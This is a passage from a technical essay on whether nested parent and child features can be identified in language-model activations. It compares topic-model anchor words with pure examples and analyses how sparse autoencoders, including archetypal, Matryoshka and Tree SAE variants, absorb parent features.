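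Wu and colleagues assume the item table is known and require single-skill items. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, only finitely many parameter values can produce the same distribution of answers, which is weaker than proving that only one can. Unlike topic shares, the levels also don't have to add up to 1.

Gu and Xu's assumption that every allowed combination of skills occurs is also less likely to hold for topics. It guarantees that some students can add but can neither multiply nor average. These students correspond to documents about fruit in general, which a corpus may not contain.

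## Pure examples of nested features in language-model activations

The equation P = AW also describes a language model's activations if each one is a sum of feature directions with non-negative strengths. The parts correspond as follows:

| Topic model | Language model |
|---|---|
| Document | Input, such as a token in its context |
| Word | Coordinate of the activation |
| Topic (column of A) | Feature direction |
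| Topic share (entry of W) | Feature strength |
| Anchor word | Coordinate that only one feature uses |
| Pure document | Pure example |

Unlike topic shares, feature strengths don't have to add up to 1.

There is no general reason to expect anchor coordinates, because rotating the axes would destroy them without changing how the features relate to one another. There are also too few coordinates, since each can anchor only one feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studies representations with 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates and assumes that the number of features is far larger, so most features would have no anchor. Pure examples are a more promising counterpart to anchor words, because a corpus can contain billions of inputs.

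### Why a child feature has no pure example

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call two features parent and child if the parent fires every time the child does. If fruit is the parent of apple, every input that activates apple also activates fruit, so apple has no pure example, however much data we collect. Fruit has a pure example if some input activates it and no other feature. Only features at the top of a hierarchy can therefore have pure examples. This is the reverse of the pattern for anchor words, where full inheritance leaves parent topics without anchors but leaf topics can keep theirs.

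### What the extreme examples look like

Let p be the direction of the fruit feature and c the direction of the apple feature. An input with fruit strength a and apple strength b has the activation

x = ap + bc.

Suppose that a is always at least κ times b, for some positive number κ. We can then split fruit's strength into κb and a non-negative remainder:

x = (a − κb)p + b(κp + c).

Every activation is therefore a non-negative combination of p and κp + c, so the data lie in a cone between these two directions. If some inputs activate only fruit and others have a = κb, the data reach both edges of the cone, and a method that looks for extreme examples returns p and the merged direction κp + c. It can't return c, which lies outside the cone. This is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem.

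The size of the error depends on κ. The table assumes p and the children's own directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| κ | Merged direction and c | Merged direction and p | Merged directions of two siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
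| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If fruit is always at least twice as strong as apple, the direction we would label "apple" points mostly towards fruit.

The merged direction corresponds to a full child topic and c to a remainder topic. As with topics, many answers fit the same data. For any number μ up to κ, including any negative number,

x = (a − μb)p + b(c + μp),

and both strengths are still non-negative. Peng and colleagues give the version with μ at or below zero, and point out that fruit and apple then fire on exactly the same inputs as before. This remains true for every μ below κ. At κ itself, fruit's new strength is zero wherever a equals κb, so fruit stops firing on those inputs. That is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues attribute to the reward for using fewer latents.

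If no input activates fruit alone, the parent can be missing from the edges too. Suppose every input activates both fruit and apple, and fruit's strength is between one and three times apple's. The edges are then p + c and 3p + c, which are both mixtures of parent and child.

### Inputs that would reveal the child's own direction

The merged direction approaches c if the corpus includes inputs on which apple is strong and fruit is negligible. Strict nesting allows such inputs because it only requires fruit to be active, at any strength, when apple is. If the two strengths are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, fruit is less than a tenth as strong as apple in 5% of inputs.

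The other features must also be negligible. With four active features of this kind, the chance that a particular one is more than ten times as strong as each of the others is 0.025%. With 32, it is about 3 in 10³³. Looking for nearly pure examples is therefore practical only when very few features are active.

We could instead compare matched inputs. If two inputs differ only in how strongly they activate apple, subtracting one's activations from the other's gives a multiple of c. An obvious way to produce such a pair is to replace "fruit" with "apple" in a sentence, but this also changes the word's spelling and possibly the strength of the fruit feature. If fruit's strength rises by 0.5 when apple's rises by 1, the difference is 0.5p + c, which is another merged direction. Averaging over many sentences removes accidental differences, but it doesn't remove a change in fruit that consistently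 accompanies the change in apple.

We can't tell from the activations alone whether fruit's strength stayed the same, because each value of μ gives different fruit strengths for the same inputs. A matched comparison adds information only if we have another reason to believe the inputs match.

Labels can only partly solve the problem. Suppose we use the average activation for all kinds of fruit as the parent and subtract it from the average for apples. If fruit always has the same strength, the parent direction p cancels, but we have also subtracted an average of the children's own directions. With C equally common and equally strong children whose directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the result and the apple direction c is √(1 − 1/C). This is 0.71 with two children and 0.95 with ten.

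### Child-minus-parent differences in WordNet

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied such differences using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts in the Gemma language model and added LLaMA-3 in the version published in 2025. These vectors describe the words a model can output, not the features active on individual inputs.

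Park and colleagues' theory requires that moving along a concept's vector changes only that concept's probability. From this, they derive that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Making an output more specifically about mammals should not also make it more about animals. If the same were true of feature directions, it would determine μ, since only one value of μ makes the child's direction perpendicular to the parent's.

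However, the measured angles are weak evidence for the theory. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects in its footnotes to the comparison with random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular. If we subtract a random vector from "mammal", the result points partly away from the random vector simply because that vector has some length. This contrast makes real parents look special but reveals little about hierarchy.

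The right angle for real parents could also come from how one estimates the vectors. As a simplification, suppose that a concept's vector is the point nearest to the origin on the flat surface through the vectors of its words. The vector is then perpendicular to every line in that surface. The mammal words are a subset of the animal words, so the "mammal" and "animal" vectors both lie in the animal surface, as does the line between them. Their difference is therefore perpendicular to the "animal" vector by construction. The same holds for any set of words and any subset of it, even a random one, as long as the surface doesn't pass through the origin.

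Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator, so this does not prove that their result is an artefact. But it is consistent with the essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which reports that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

A hierarchy can also appear in word vectors without perpendicular directions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) looks for the directions along which the vectors for words in parts of WordNet vary most. The first directions separate broad categories, and later ones separate finer ones. The pattern appears in large language models and in word2vec, a simple model trained on which words occur near each other. The vectors for "apple" and "banana" could therefore share a component because people use the words in similar contexts, even if the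 model has no separate fruit feature.

### Weak points in the cone argument

The argument that a child has no pure example needs only strict nesting. The geometry of the cone needs several further assumptions.

The directions can have negative entries, because the argument doesn't depend on the signs of the coordinates. But the strengths must be non-negative. If fruit's strength could be negative, the inputs could spread across the whole plane containing p and c, and there would be no edges.

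Even when strengths are non-negative, the feature directions are all edges of their cone only if each lies outside the cone formed by the others. This is unlikely when there are far more features than dimensions. If the directions are random and there are well over twice as many of them as dimensions, their cone almost certainly covers the whole space and has no edges. The fruit and apple cone then describes only what happens when the other features stay fixed.

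Looking for the points farthest from the centre doesn't find pure examples of a feature, because the farthest inputs are likely to be those with many strong features. Adding a second topic to a document reduces the share of the first, since topic shares add up to 1, but feature strengths don't have to add up to a fixed total. If an input activates fruit and an unrelated feature, each with strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular, it is 1.41 times as far from zero as a pure example of fruit with strength 1.

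Activations often include a constant vector, called a bias, which moves the tip of the cone away from zero. We have to subtract the bias before we can read directions from the cone's edges. Subtracting the average activation instead can give different directions. If half the inputs have activation p (the parent alone) and the other half have p + c (the parent and child), the average is p + 0.5c, and subtracting it leaves −0.5c and 0.5c. This removes the parent and leaves only the child's direction, because we have in effect taken a matched difference.

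**Addition.** The cone also assumes that the model adds a parent direction to a separate child direction. It might instead store "apple" as a single vector that overlaps with the vectors for other fruits. We could still write this vector as p + c, but the split would be our choice. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on the small language model Pythia-160m that fits this possibility. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations made words for the parent category more likely, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. They attribute the effect to the family's directions as a group, not to a unique parent direction.

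Features may also have more complicated shapes than single directions. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features whose strengths vary together could produce the curved shapes other researchers have found.

Features may not be strictly nested even when the concepts they represent are. For example, text about the company Apple may activate a feature for the word "apple" without activating fruit. If even a few inputs do this, the exact cone has c as an edge, though a practical method might discard those inputs as noise. Spelling gives cleaner cases, since the word "short" always starts with S, but the model might represent the first letter only when it is useful.

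### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, train sparse autoencoders whose directions must be weighted averages of data points. Their aim was to make the results more stable, since training the same autoencoder twice can give quite different directions. If D is the table of learned directions and X the table of activations, the constraint is

D = SX,

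where the entries of S are non-negative and each row adds up to 1.

When the zero point is at the tip of the fruit and apple cone, this constraint rules out c for any positive κ, because weighted averages of points in the cone stay in the cone. The closest they can get to c is the merged direction. The constraint doesn't require each direction to be on an edge of the cone, so the learned apple direction can contain even more of the parent than the merged direction does.

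The practical version makes such mixing more likely. Listing all the extreme points of a large dataset is impossible, so Fel and colleagues first group the data with K-means and replace each group with its average. For the image model DINOv2, they reduced over 250 million activations to 32,000 averages, each covering about 8,000 activations. A rare input with a strong apple feature and a weak fruit feature would have little effect on such an average. For example, if fruit (p) always has strength 1 and apple (c) is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1, the edge is p + c but the average is p + 0.5c. The cosine with c falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

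Two details of the method weaken this conclusion. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance away from the weighted averages, which may be enough to reach c, although the constraint doesn't make c more likely than other directions within that distance. Fel and colleagues also standardize their data, which normally includes subtracting the mean and so puts zero inside the cloud of points. Every direction in which the data vary is then a multiple of some weighted average, so even the strict constraint limits only the length of a learned direction, not where it points. The argument that archetypal autoencoders can't return c therefore applies only if the mean hasn't been subtracted.

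On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder learned much more stable directions than a standard autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active. Fel and colleagues matched the directions from repeated runs, and the average cosine between matched directions was 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version and 0.54 for the standard one. Both explained about 89% of the variation in the data. But a stable direction can still merge several features, since the edges of the cone are the same in every run.

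They also tested whether the method finds known objects. They made 12 sets of images, each image combining four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that could detect it. Average accuracy across four image models was about 95% to 96% for the archetypal autoencoders and 81% to 83% for the standard one. These percentages make every method look better than it is, since always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The gain is still notable because no image contained only one object. However, the objects had no parent and child features by design, and all the models process images, so the results don't show what happens to nested features in text.

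Zhang and colleagues argue that the archetypal constraint prevents an autoencoder from learning a pure child direction. They use "child direction" to mean the full direction, including the parent component, and they describe the argument as a heuristic that needs an extra assumption. The conclusion doesn't follow from their data model, in which each child is active independently with probability 0.3. With 16 children, about 28 of every 20,000 inputs would activate only a particular child, and each of these inputs is exactly the full child direction. The direction c, which excludes the parent component, is harder to recover.

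### What identifiability theory assumes

Only some theories of sparse autoencoders rely on pure examples to establish when data determine the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder with enough latents can recover every feature as the features become extremely sparse, if no two directions reinforce each other. In this limit, almost every input with any active feature has only one, so the theorem effectively assumes pure examples. It therefore doesn't cover a strictly nested child feature, which is active only when its parent is.

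*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a fixed limit, and imposes further conditions on the data. Its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, which may not include a parent feature. If fruit always appears with either apple or banana, and at the same strength, two merged directions (fruit plus apple and fruit plus banana) can replace all three features.

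According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recovering feature strengths from noisy data also requires limited overlap between directions, or a similar condition, even if we know the directions. The paper adds that researchers know little about whether sparse autoencoders learn suitable directions. Nesting could make such directions harder to learn, since the merged directions of siblings overlap more as κ increases.

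Peng and colleagues treat nesting explicitly. Their first theorem assumes that at most K features are active at once and that the inputs thoroughly explore every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, the true features are the only exact description with the same number of features and the same limit K. Any exact description with fewer features must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once. The theorem doesn't need pure examples, but strict nesting violates the assumption about combinations. If apple is nested under fruit, for example, no input activates apple without fruit.

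Their second theorem covers autoencoders that are too small to learn every feature. It requires that, for any two features, each occurs without the other in at least some fixed share of its inputs. This is Ge and Zou's condition on shared words, applied to inputs. Under this condition, the only feature active in every input that activates a given feature is that feature itself. Strict nesting breaks the condition, since every input that activates apple also activates fruit.

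The third theorem handles families with one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child fire, so there are no parent-only inputs. The proof again looks for features that always occur together:

1. The inputs that activate apple have only fruit and apple in common.
2. The inputs that activate banana have only fruit and banana in common.
3. Fruit is the one feature these two pairs share, which separates it from its children.

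The theorem shows that a large enough autoencoder has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as fruit, apple and banana, provided the family is common enough and the autoencoder's error is close to the minimum. The directions aren't unique, because different values of μ give the same firing pattern.

The theorem also requires the active strengths to cover every combination of values between 0 and 1. Fruit is then sometimes negligible beside apple, so κ is zero. The assumption fails if apple can never be stronger than fruit, or if both always have strength 1. These are also the cases where an autoencoder can learn a merged direction and stop using the parent on some inputs.

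The theorem requires a family's frequency to exceed a constant times the combined frequency of the families that don't fit in the autoencoder. This constant doesn't depend on the total number of features, but in the published proof it is above 10³⁰⁰⁰ with 32 active features and a moderate value of 0.5 for the parameter that limits overlap between directions. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible in principle but gives no useful estimate of how large an autoencoder has to be. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weak, and they recover many more features in simulations. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and they provide computer-checked proofs.

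Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across autoencoders trained on different datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. These results suggest that many directions are stable, but a direction that merges a parent and child feature could also be stable if the strengths of the two features are related in the same way across datasets. Peng and colleagues leave tests on a language model's internal activations for future work.

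## What sparse autoencoders learn from nested features

If apple never occurs without fruit, the activations alone don't determine how much of the fruit direction belongs in the apple latent. A sparse autoencoder still learns a specific amount, and its sparsity penalty favours the largest amount the data allow.

### Why a merged latent costs less

Let the fruit direction p and the apple direction c be perpendicular unit vectors. An input that activates both with strength 1 has the activation p + c. If the autoencoder has a latent for each direction, both fire with strength 1, so the basic penalty applies to a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing along p + c reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

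The penalty on latent strengths is lowest when every input has its own latent, whatever features produced that input. If every latent's direction has length 1, then by the triangle inequality, the strengths in an exact reconstruction add up to at least the length of the activation. Only latents pointing in the same direction as the activation reach this minimum. An autoencoder has far too few latents to give every input its own.

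More generally, when fruit's strength a is always at least κ times apple's strength b, an apple latent that includes an amount μ of the fruit direction, up to κ, gives a summed strength of

(a − μb) + b√(1 + μ²).

This falls as μ rises, so the penalty is smallest at μ = κ, the merged direction at the edge of the cone. The table shows how much this choice reduces the penalty on an input where apple has strength 1 and fruit has strength κ.

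| κ | Cost with separate latents | Cost with a merged latent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 25% |

Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of their summed strength. Merging then reduces the count from two to one even if fruit is only a tenth as strong as apple.

Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for features that always have strength 1. They use a number δ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption:

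1. The fruit latent keeps the direction p, while the apple latent has the direction c + δp.
2. The encoder makes apple suppress the fruit latent, so on inputs with both features the fruit latent fires at 1 − δ and the apple latent at 1. Together they rebuild p + c exactly.
3. On inputs with fruit alone, only the fruit latent fires, at strength 1.
4. The average summed strength is the frequency of inputs with both features times (2 − δ), plus the frequency of fruit-only inputs. It is lowest at δ = 1.

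In this proof, the apple latent's direction gets longer as δ rises, so the penalty for an input with both features falls from 2 to 1. But without a limit on length, an autoencoder could make the penalty arbitrarily small by using long directions and tiny strengths. If we keep the directions at length 1, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41, so the conclusion still holds.

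The reduction in loss depends only on how often fruit and apple occur together. Fruit-only inputs add the same loss for every δ, so having more of them does not discourage absorption.

### How pure examples change the answer

Pure examples also affect which latents have the lowest sparsity penalty. The next table lists the latents that reconstruct every input exactly with the lowest penalty, assuming all strengths are 1. These results follow from the triangle inequality and do not come from a published source.

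| Inputs in the data | Latents available | Cheapest directions | Does a fruit latent fire when apple is present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit alone, fruit with apple | 2 | Fruit, merged fruit and apple | No |
| Fruit alone, apple alone, fruit with apple | 2 | Fruit, apple | Yes, if fruit is present |
| Fruit alone, apple alone, fruit with apple | 3 | Fruit, apple, merged fruit and apple | No |
| Fruit with apple, fruit with banana | 3 | Merged fruit and apple, merged fruit and banana | There is no fruit latent |

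With two latents, apple-only inputs prevent absorption because the merged direction can't reconstruct them. But if there is a spare latent, the merged direction returns even though each feature appears alone in some inputs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this as feature composition, giving the example of one latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". The sparsity penalty can therefore produce merged latents without nesting. Nesting makes this easier because the merged latent can replace the apple latent instead of requiring an extra latent.

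The fruit latent survives only if there are fruit-only inputs, because the two merged latents are enough without them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as several specific latents together covering the inputs of a broad one. Removing the fruit-only inputs from this example therefore turns absorption into splitting.

### Absorption in small experiments

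Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent feature was active in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features, the child, could fire only with the parent, the child's latent learned a direction that combined both features, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

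The parent still occurred without this child in 20% of inputs, but these pure examples did not prevent absorption. The child no longer had any pure examples. The penalty was the same in both runs, so the comparison shows that removing a child's pure examples can trigger absorption when latents are scarce.

In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present, so absorption was weaker but still substantial. The penalty seems too small to explain this much absorption. With the loss in the paper's proof and the stated penalty coefficient of 0.00003, the best δ would be only about 0.0003, because a merged direction reconstructs child-only inputs incorrectly. Training may have stopped before reaching the minimum, or the actual loss may have given these errors less weight.

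Varying the parent's strength also produced partial absorption. When both features had strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent at 1.27. These numbers fit the cone formula with μ = 0.78, since 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent stopped firing. The child latent therefore supplies a fixed amount of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds the rest.

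Absorption does not require a penalty on summed strength. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in an autoencoder trained on data with 12 features and limited to an average of two latents per input. The probabilities they give imply that an average of 2.14 features were active per input, slightly more than the budget allowed. Complete absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption would also occur with a larger budget.

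### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, with "starts with S" as the parent of words such as "short". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the probes with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for that model. None of the autoencoders performed as well as the probes.

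In one layer, a latent for "starts with S" fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fired instead. The cosine between the "short" latent's direction and that of the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the main S latent. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe direction from it. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the letter information in place of the main S latent and that the model used it.

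If the two features' own directions are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.12 corresponds to a κ of about 0.12. Merging then reduces the summed strength by only about 10% but removes one active latent. Limits on the number of active latents may therefore encourage the absorption of weak parent features more than the basic penalty does.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens where the probe identified the letter but none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of tokens correctly classified by the probe that meet these conditions. It probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes cases where the parent latent fires weakly or several latents share its role. The test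 also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own, trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in autoencoders with fewer active latents or more latents overall. Letters and words are nested the same way however the autoencoder is trained, so these differences point to the sparsity constraint and the number of latents. Spelling can't show what effect pure examples of the child would have, because no text contains the word "short" without its first letter.

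### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups. In the largest experiment, the first group has 2,048 latents, the next has those and 4,096 more, and the last has all 65,536. Each group must rebuild the activation without help from latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

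‖x − x̂ₘ‖², added up over the group sizes m.

Suppose the fruit latent is in the first group and the apple latent is in a later one. For the input p + c, the first group has a squared error of 1 if the fruit latent fires at full strength, because only c is missing. If the fruit latent fires at 1 − δ, the error rises to 1 + δ². Complete absorption (δ = 1) therefore doubles the error, but slight absorption barely changes it. If parent and child are first introduced in the same group, the nested loss does not protect the parent from absorption at all. More than half of the latents in the largest experiment belong only to the last group.

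Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka sparse autoencoders on a tree of artificial features. A standard autoencoder's parent latents stopped firing when their children were active, while the Matryoshka version recovered features close to the true ones. The nested loss may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the Matryoshka version also adjusted its penalty to match the true average number of active features, 1.23. Nobody knows that average for a real model.

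On a small model trained on children's stories, a standard autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent stopped firing on "Lily" because a new latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and kept the general one intact.

The Gemma-2-2B experiment used Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. The baseline in the table, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch. Both autoencoders averaged 40 active latents per token.

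| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer to train than the baseline. Its reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance, but with more active latents they preserved the language model's predictions about as well as the baseline's did. It had no clear advantage on models trained to play board games.

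Both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order, so the tenfold difference in absorption must come from the training method. A lack of pure examples therefore doesn't force the parent latent to stop firing. Variations of the method support this conclusion, since absorption increased when Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight or used three groups instead of five.

A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that the child's direction is free of the parent's, because the test only checks whether the parent fires. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. It explained 42% of the variation in the directions from a Matryoshka autoencoder and 55% in those from a BatchTopK autoencoder. Matryoshka latents therefore share less information with one another, but these figures don't separately measure what parents and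 children share.

The nested loss can also distort the parent's direction. Suppose every fruit input contains either apple or banana, equally often, and the first group has room for only one fruit latent. The direction that best reconstructs these inputs is p plus half of each child's direction, which has a cosine of only 0.82 with p. Fruit-only inputs would move it back towards p. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that in their data, the first latent need not align with the parent without an additional assumption.

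### Finding parent and child latents

Even if a parent latent keeps firing, we still have to work out which latents are its children. A common test is activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can link unrelated latents.

One of their examples is a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. It has perfect coverage of many specific latents only because it fires so often. Another latent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It has perfect coverage of three other latents, but one of these fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent, its supposed parent, fires only weakly on those words.

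Absorption causes the opposite error. If a fruit latent never fires on apple inputs, its coverage of apple is zero, even though every apple is a fruit.

Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect when the child latent fires and take the probe's direction as the true direction of the child concept. The latents count as parent and child only if both their directions align with the probe's. In the example above, the political latent fails, while two latents for specific kinds of time expression pass. Coverage is still needed, because a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligns with the probe for "Monday" even better than the time latent does.

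The new condition depends on what the probe learns. In our idealized example, the direction that best separates apple inputs from everything else is c alone, since other fruit inputs also contain p. The fruit latent would then score zero, and the test would reject a true pair. Many plausible pairs do pass, so real probes evidently keep some of the parent's direction. Still, a failed test is weak evidence against a parent-child relation.

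A Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only if its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the training loss requires the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on, to each rebuild the activation. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more children.

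This prevents a child latent from firing when its assigned parent is inactive. The child could still absorb most of the parent's direction and leave the parent firing very weakly, although the nested loss discourages this. A latent elsewhere in the tree could also absorb the parent.

Cao and colleagues tested the Tree SAE on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents. It showed about as much absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders and much less than a standard one. The Tree SAE and Matryoshka autoencoders both use a nested loss, so this result doesn't show whether the Tree SAE's rule about when child latents can fire reduces absorption further. The Tree SAE also reconstructed the activations better than either alternative.

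The Tree SAE found more parent-child pairs that satisfied both the coverage and reconstruction conditions. This comparison partly favours the Tree SAE, because pairs taken from its tree satisfy coverage by construction. But it also did best when the researchers ignored the tree and searched for pairs using co-activation. Some pairs in its tree still fail the reconstruction condition, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rigid structure leaves more latents unused than other methods do.

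### When a parent replaces its children

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a shared parent latent replaces the child latents. In HiPACE, each active child contributes the parent direction p plus α times a direction of its own, so p never occurs alone. If k children are active, the activation contains k copies of p.

Their theory assumes that the autoencoder pays a fixed price for each active latent and compares two ways to describe such an input:

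| Description | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each active child | k | 0 |
| One shared parent latent | 1 | α²k |

The shared latent saves the price of k − 1 latents but adds an error of α²k. It is therefore cheaper when the price is above

α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three. With only one active child, the shared latent is never the better choice, because both descriptions use one latent and only the child latent is exact.

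Each child's latent points along p + αc, where c is the child's own direction, and fires without a parent latent. Chanin and colleagues would call this complete absorption, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as the alternative to absorption. A method can therefore reduce absorption in one sense and increase it in the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "absorption" has several meanings and that their theorem concerns only which latents the dictionary contains.

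Zhang and colleagues first compared the formula with simulated data for 30 combinations of family size and α². They calculated which description gave the lower loss for each input, then found the sparsity penalty at which the shared latent did so for at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The formula predicted this penalty to within 5.3% in all 30 cases. They did not train an autoencoder for this check, which uses the same two losses that define the threshold. It mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for inputs with different numbers of active children.

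They also trained autoencoders on 16 combinations, this time limiting the number of active latents. The formula predicted the transition to within one step of this limit in 12 of them. The four misses were all in families of 16 children, where the autoencoder kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions. This is a more informative test of the theory, and it suggests that comparing only two descriptions is too simple for large families.

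The evidence from real models is less direct. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160m, using public autoencoders and families of words from WordNet. They measured how often the words in a family shared the same strongest latent. The theory predicted less sharing in families with a higher estimated threshold, and they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. They found a correlation of +0.41, which they attributed partly to family size, because it affects both how often words share a latent by chance and the estimate of the threshold.

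They then developed another measure on 50 families. It compares how well the autoencoder's directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match the individual children. Before testing new families, they fixed the measure and the rest of the analysis. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were:

| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
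| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations, so the pattern does not seem to be an accident of the original selection. However, the measure uses a different estimate of the family direction in each layer, and the signal was weaker in layer 9 and absent in layer 3. Within each layer, all families share the same autoencoder and limit on active latents, so we can't infer from the correlations whether changing that limit would change how the autoencoder represents a family.

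Zhang and colleagues also propose a different threshold for Matryoshka autoencoders, assuming that the first latent already matches the parent direction. Their argument is heuristic, like their argument about archetypal autoencoders.

### Varying the parent-only inputs

The experiments above don't isolate the effect of parent-only inputs. Chanin and colleagues changed how often the child occurred alone, but they always included parent-only inputs. Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss, and Cao and colleagues changed both the loss and the architecture. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the parent direction never occurs alone, so those results concern the penalty on active latents.

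Artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could provide such a test. Each child feature fires only with its parent, and users can set how often each feature fires. If fruit fires on 5% of inputs, and apple and banana fire on 2% each but never together, then a fifth of fruit inputs contain neither child. Lowering the children's frequencies increases this share without changing how often fruit fires.

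*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two measures for this kind of data. One compares the learned directions with the true ones. The other compares when latents and features fire, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed firings and false alarms. We need both measures because a fruit latent that doesn't fire on apple or banana can still have exactly the right direction.

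The next table gives calculated predictions, not experimental results, for a fruit feature with two equally common children and all strengths equal to 1. The calculations assume that the standard autoencoder absorbs both children completely. The Matryoshka figures include only the error of a first group with one fruit latent.

| Fruit inputs without a child | Standard: F1 score | Standard: cosine with fruit | Matryoshka: F1 score | Matryoshka: cosine with fruit |
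|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| None | No fruit latent | No fruit latent | 1 | 0.82 |

If these predictions are right, a lack of parent-only inputs makes a standard autoencoder's fruit latent fire on fewer and fewer fruit inputs, while a Matryoshka autoencoder's fruit latent keeps firing but its direction drifts towards the average of its children's directions. A test would have to check both firing and direction to detect both problems. *SynthSAEBench* also notes that nobody knows how strongly real language-model features are nested, so such a test could measure the effect of parent-only inputs but not how common the problem is in practice.
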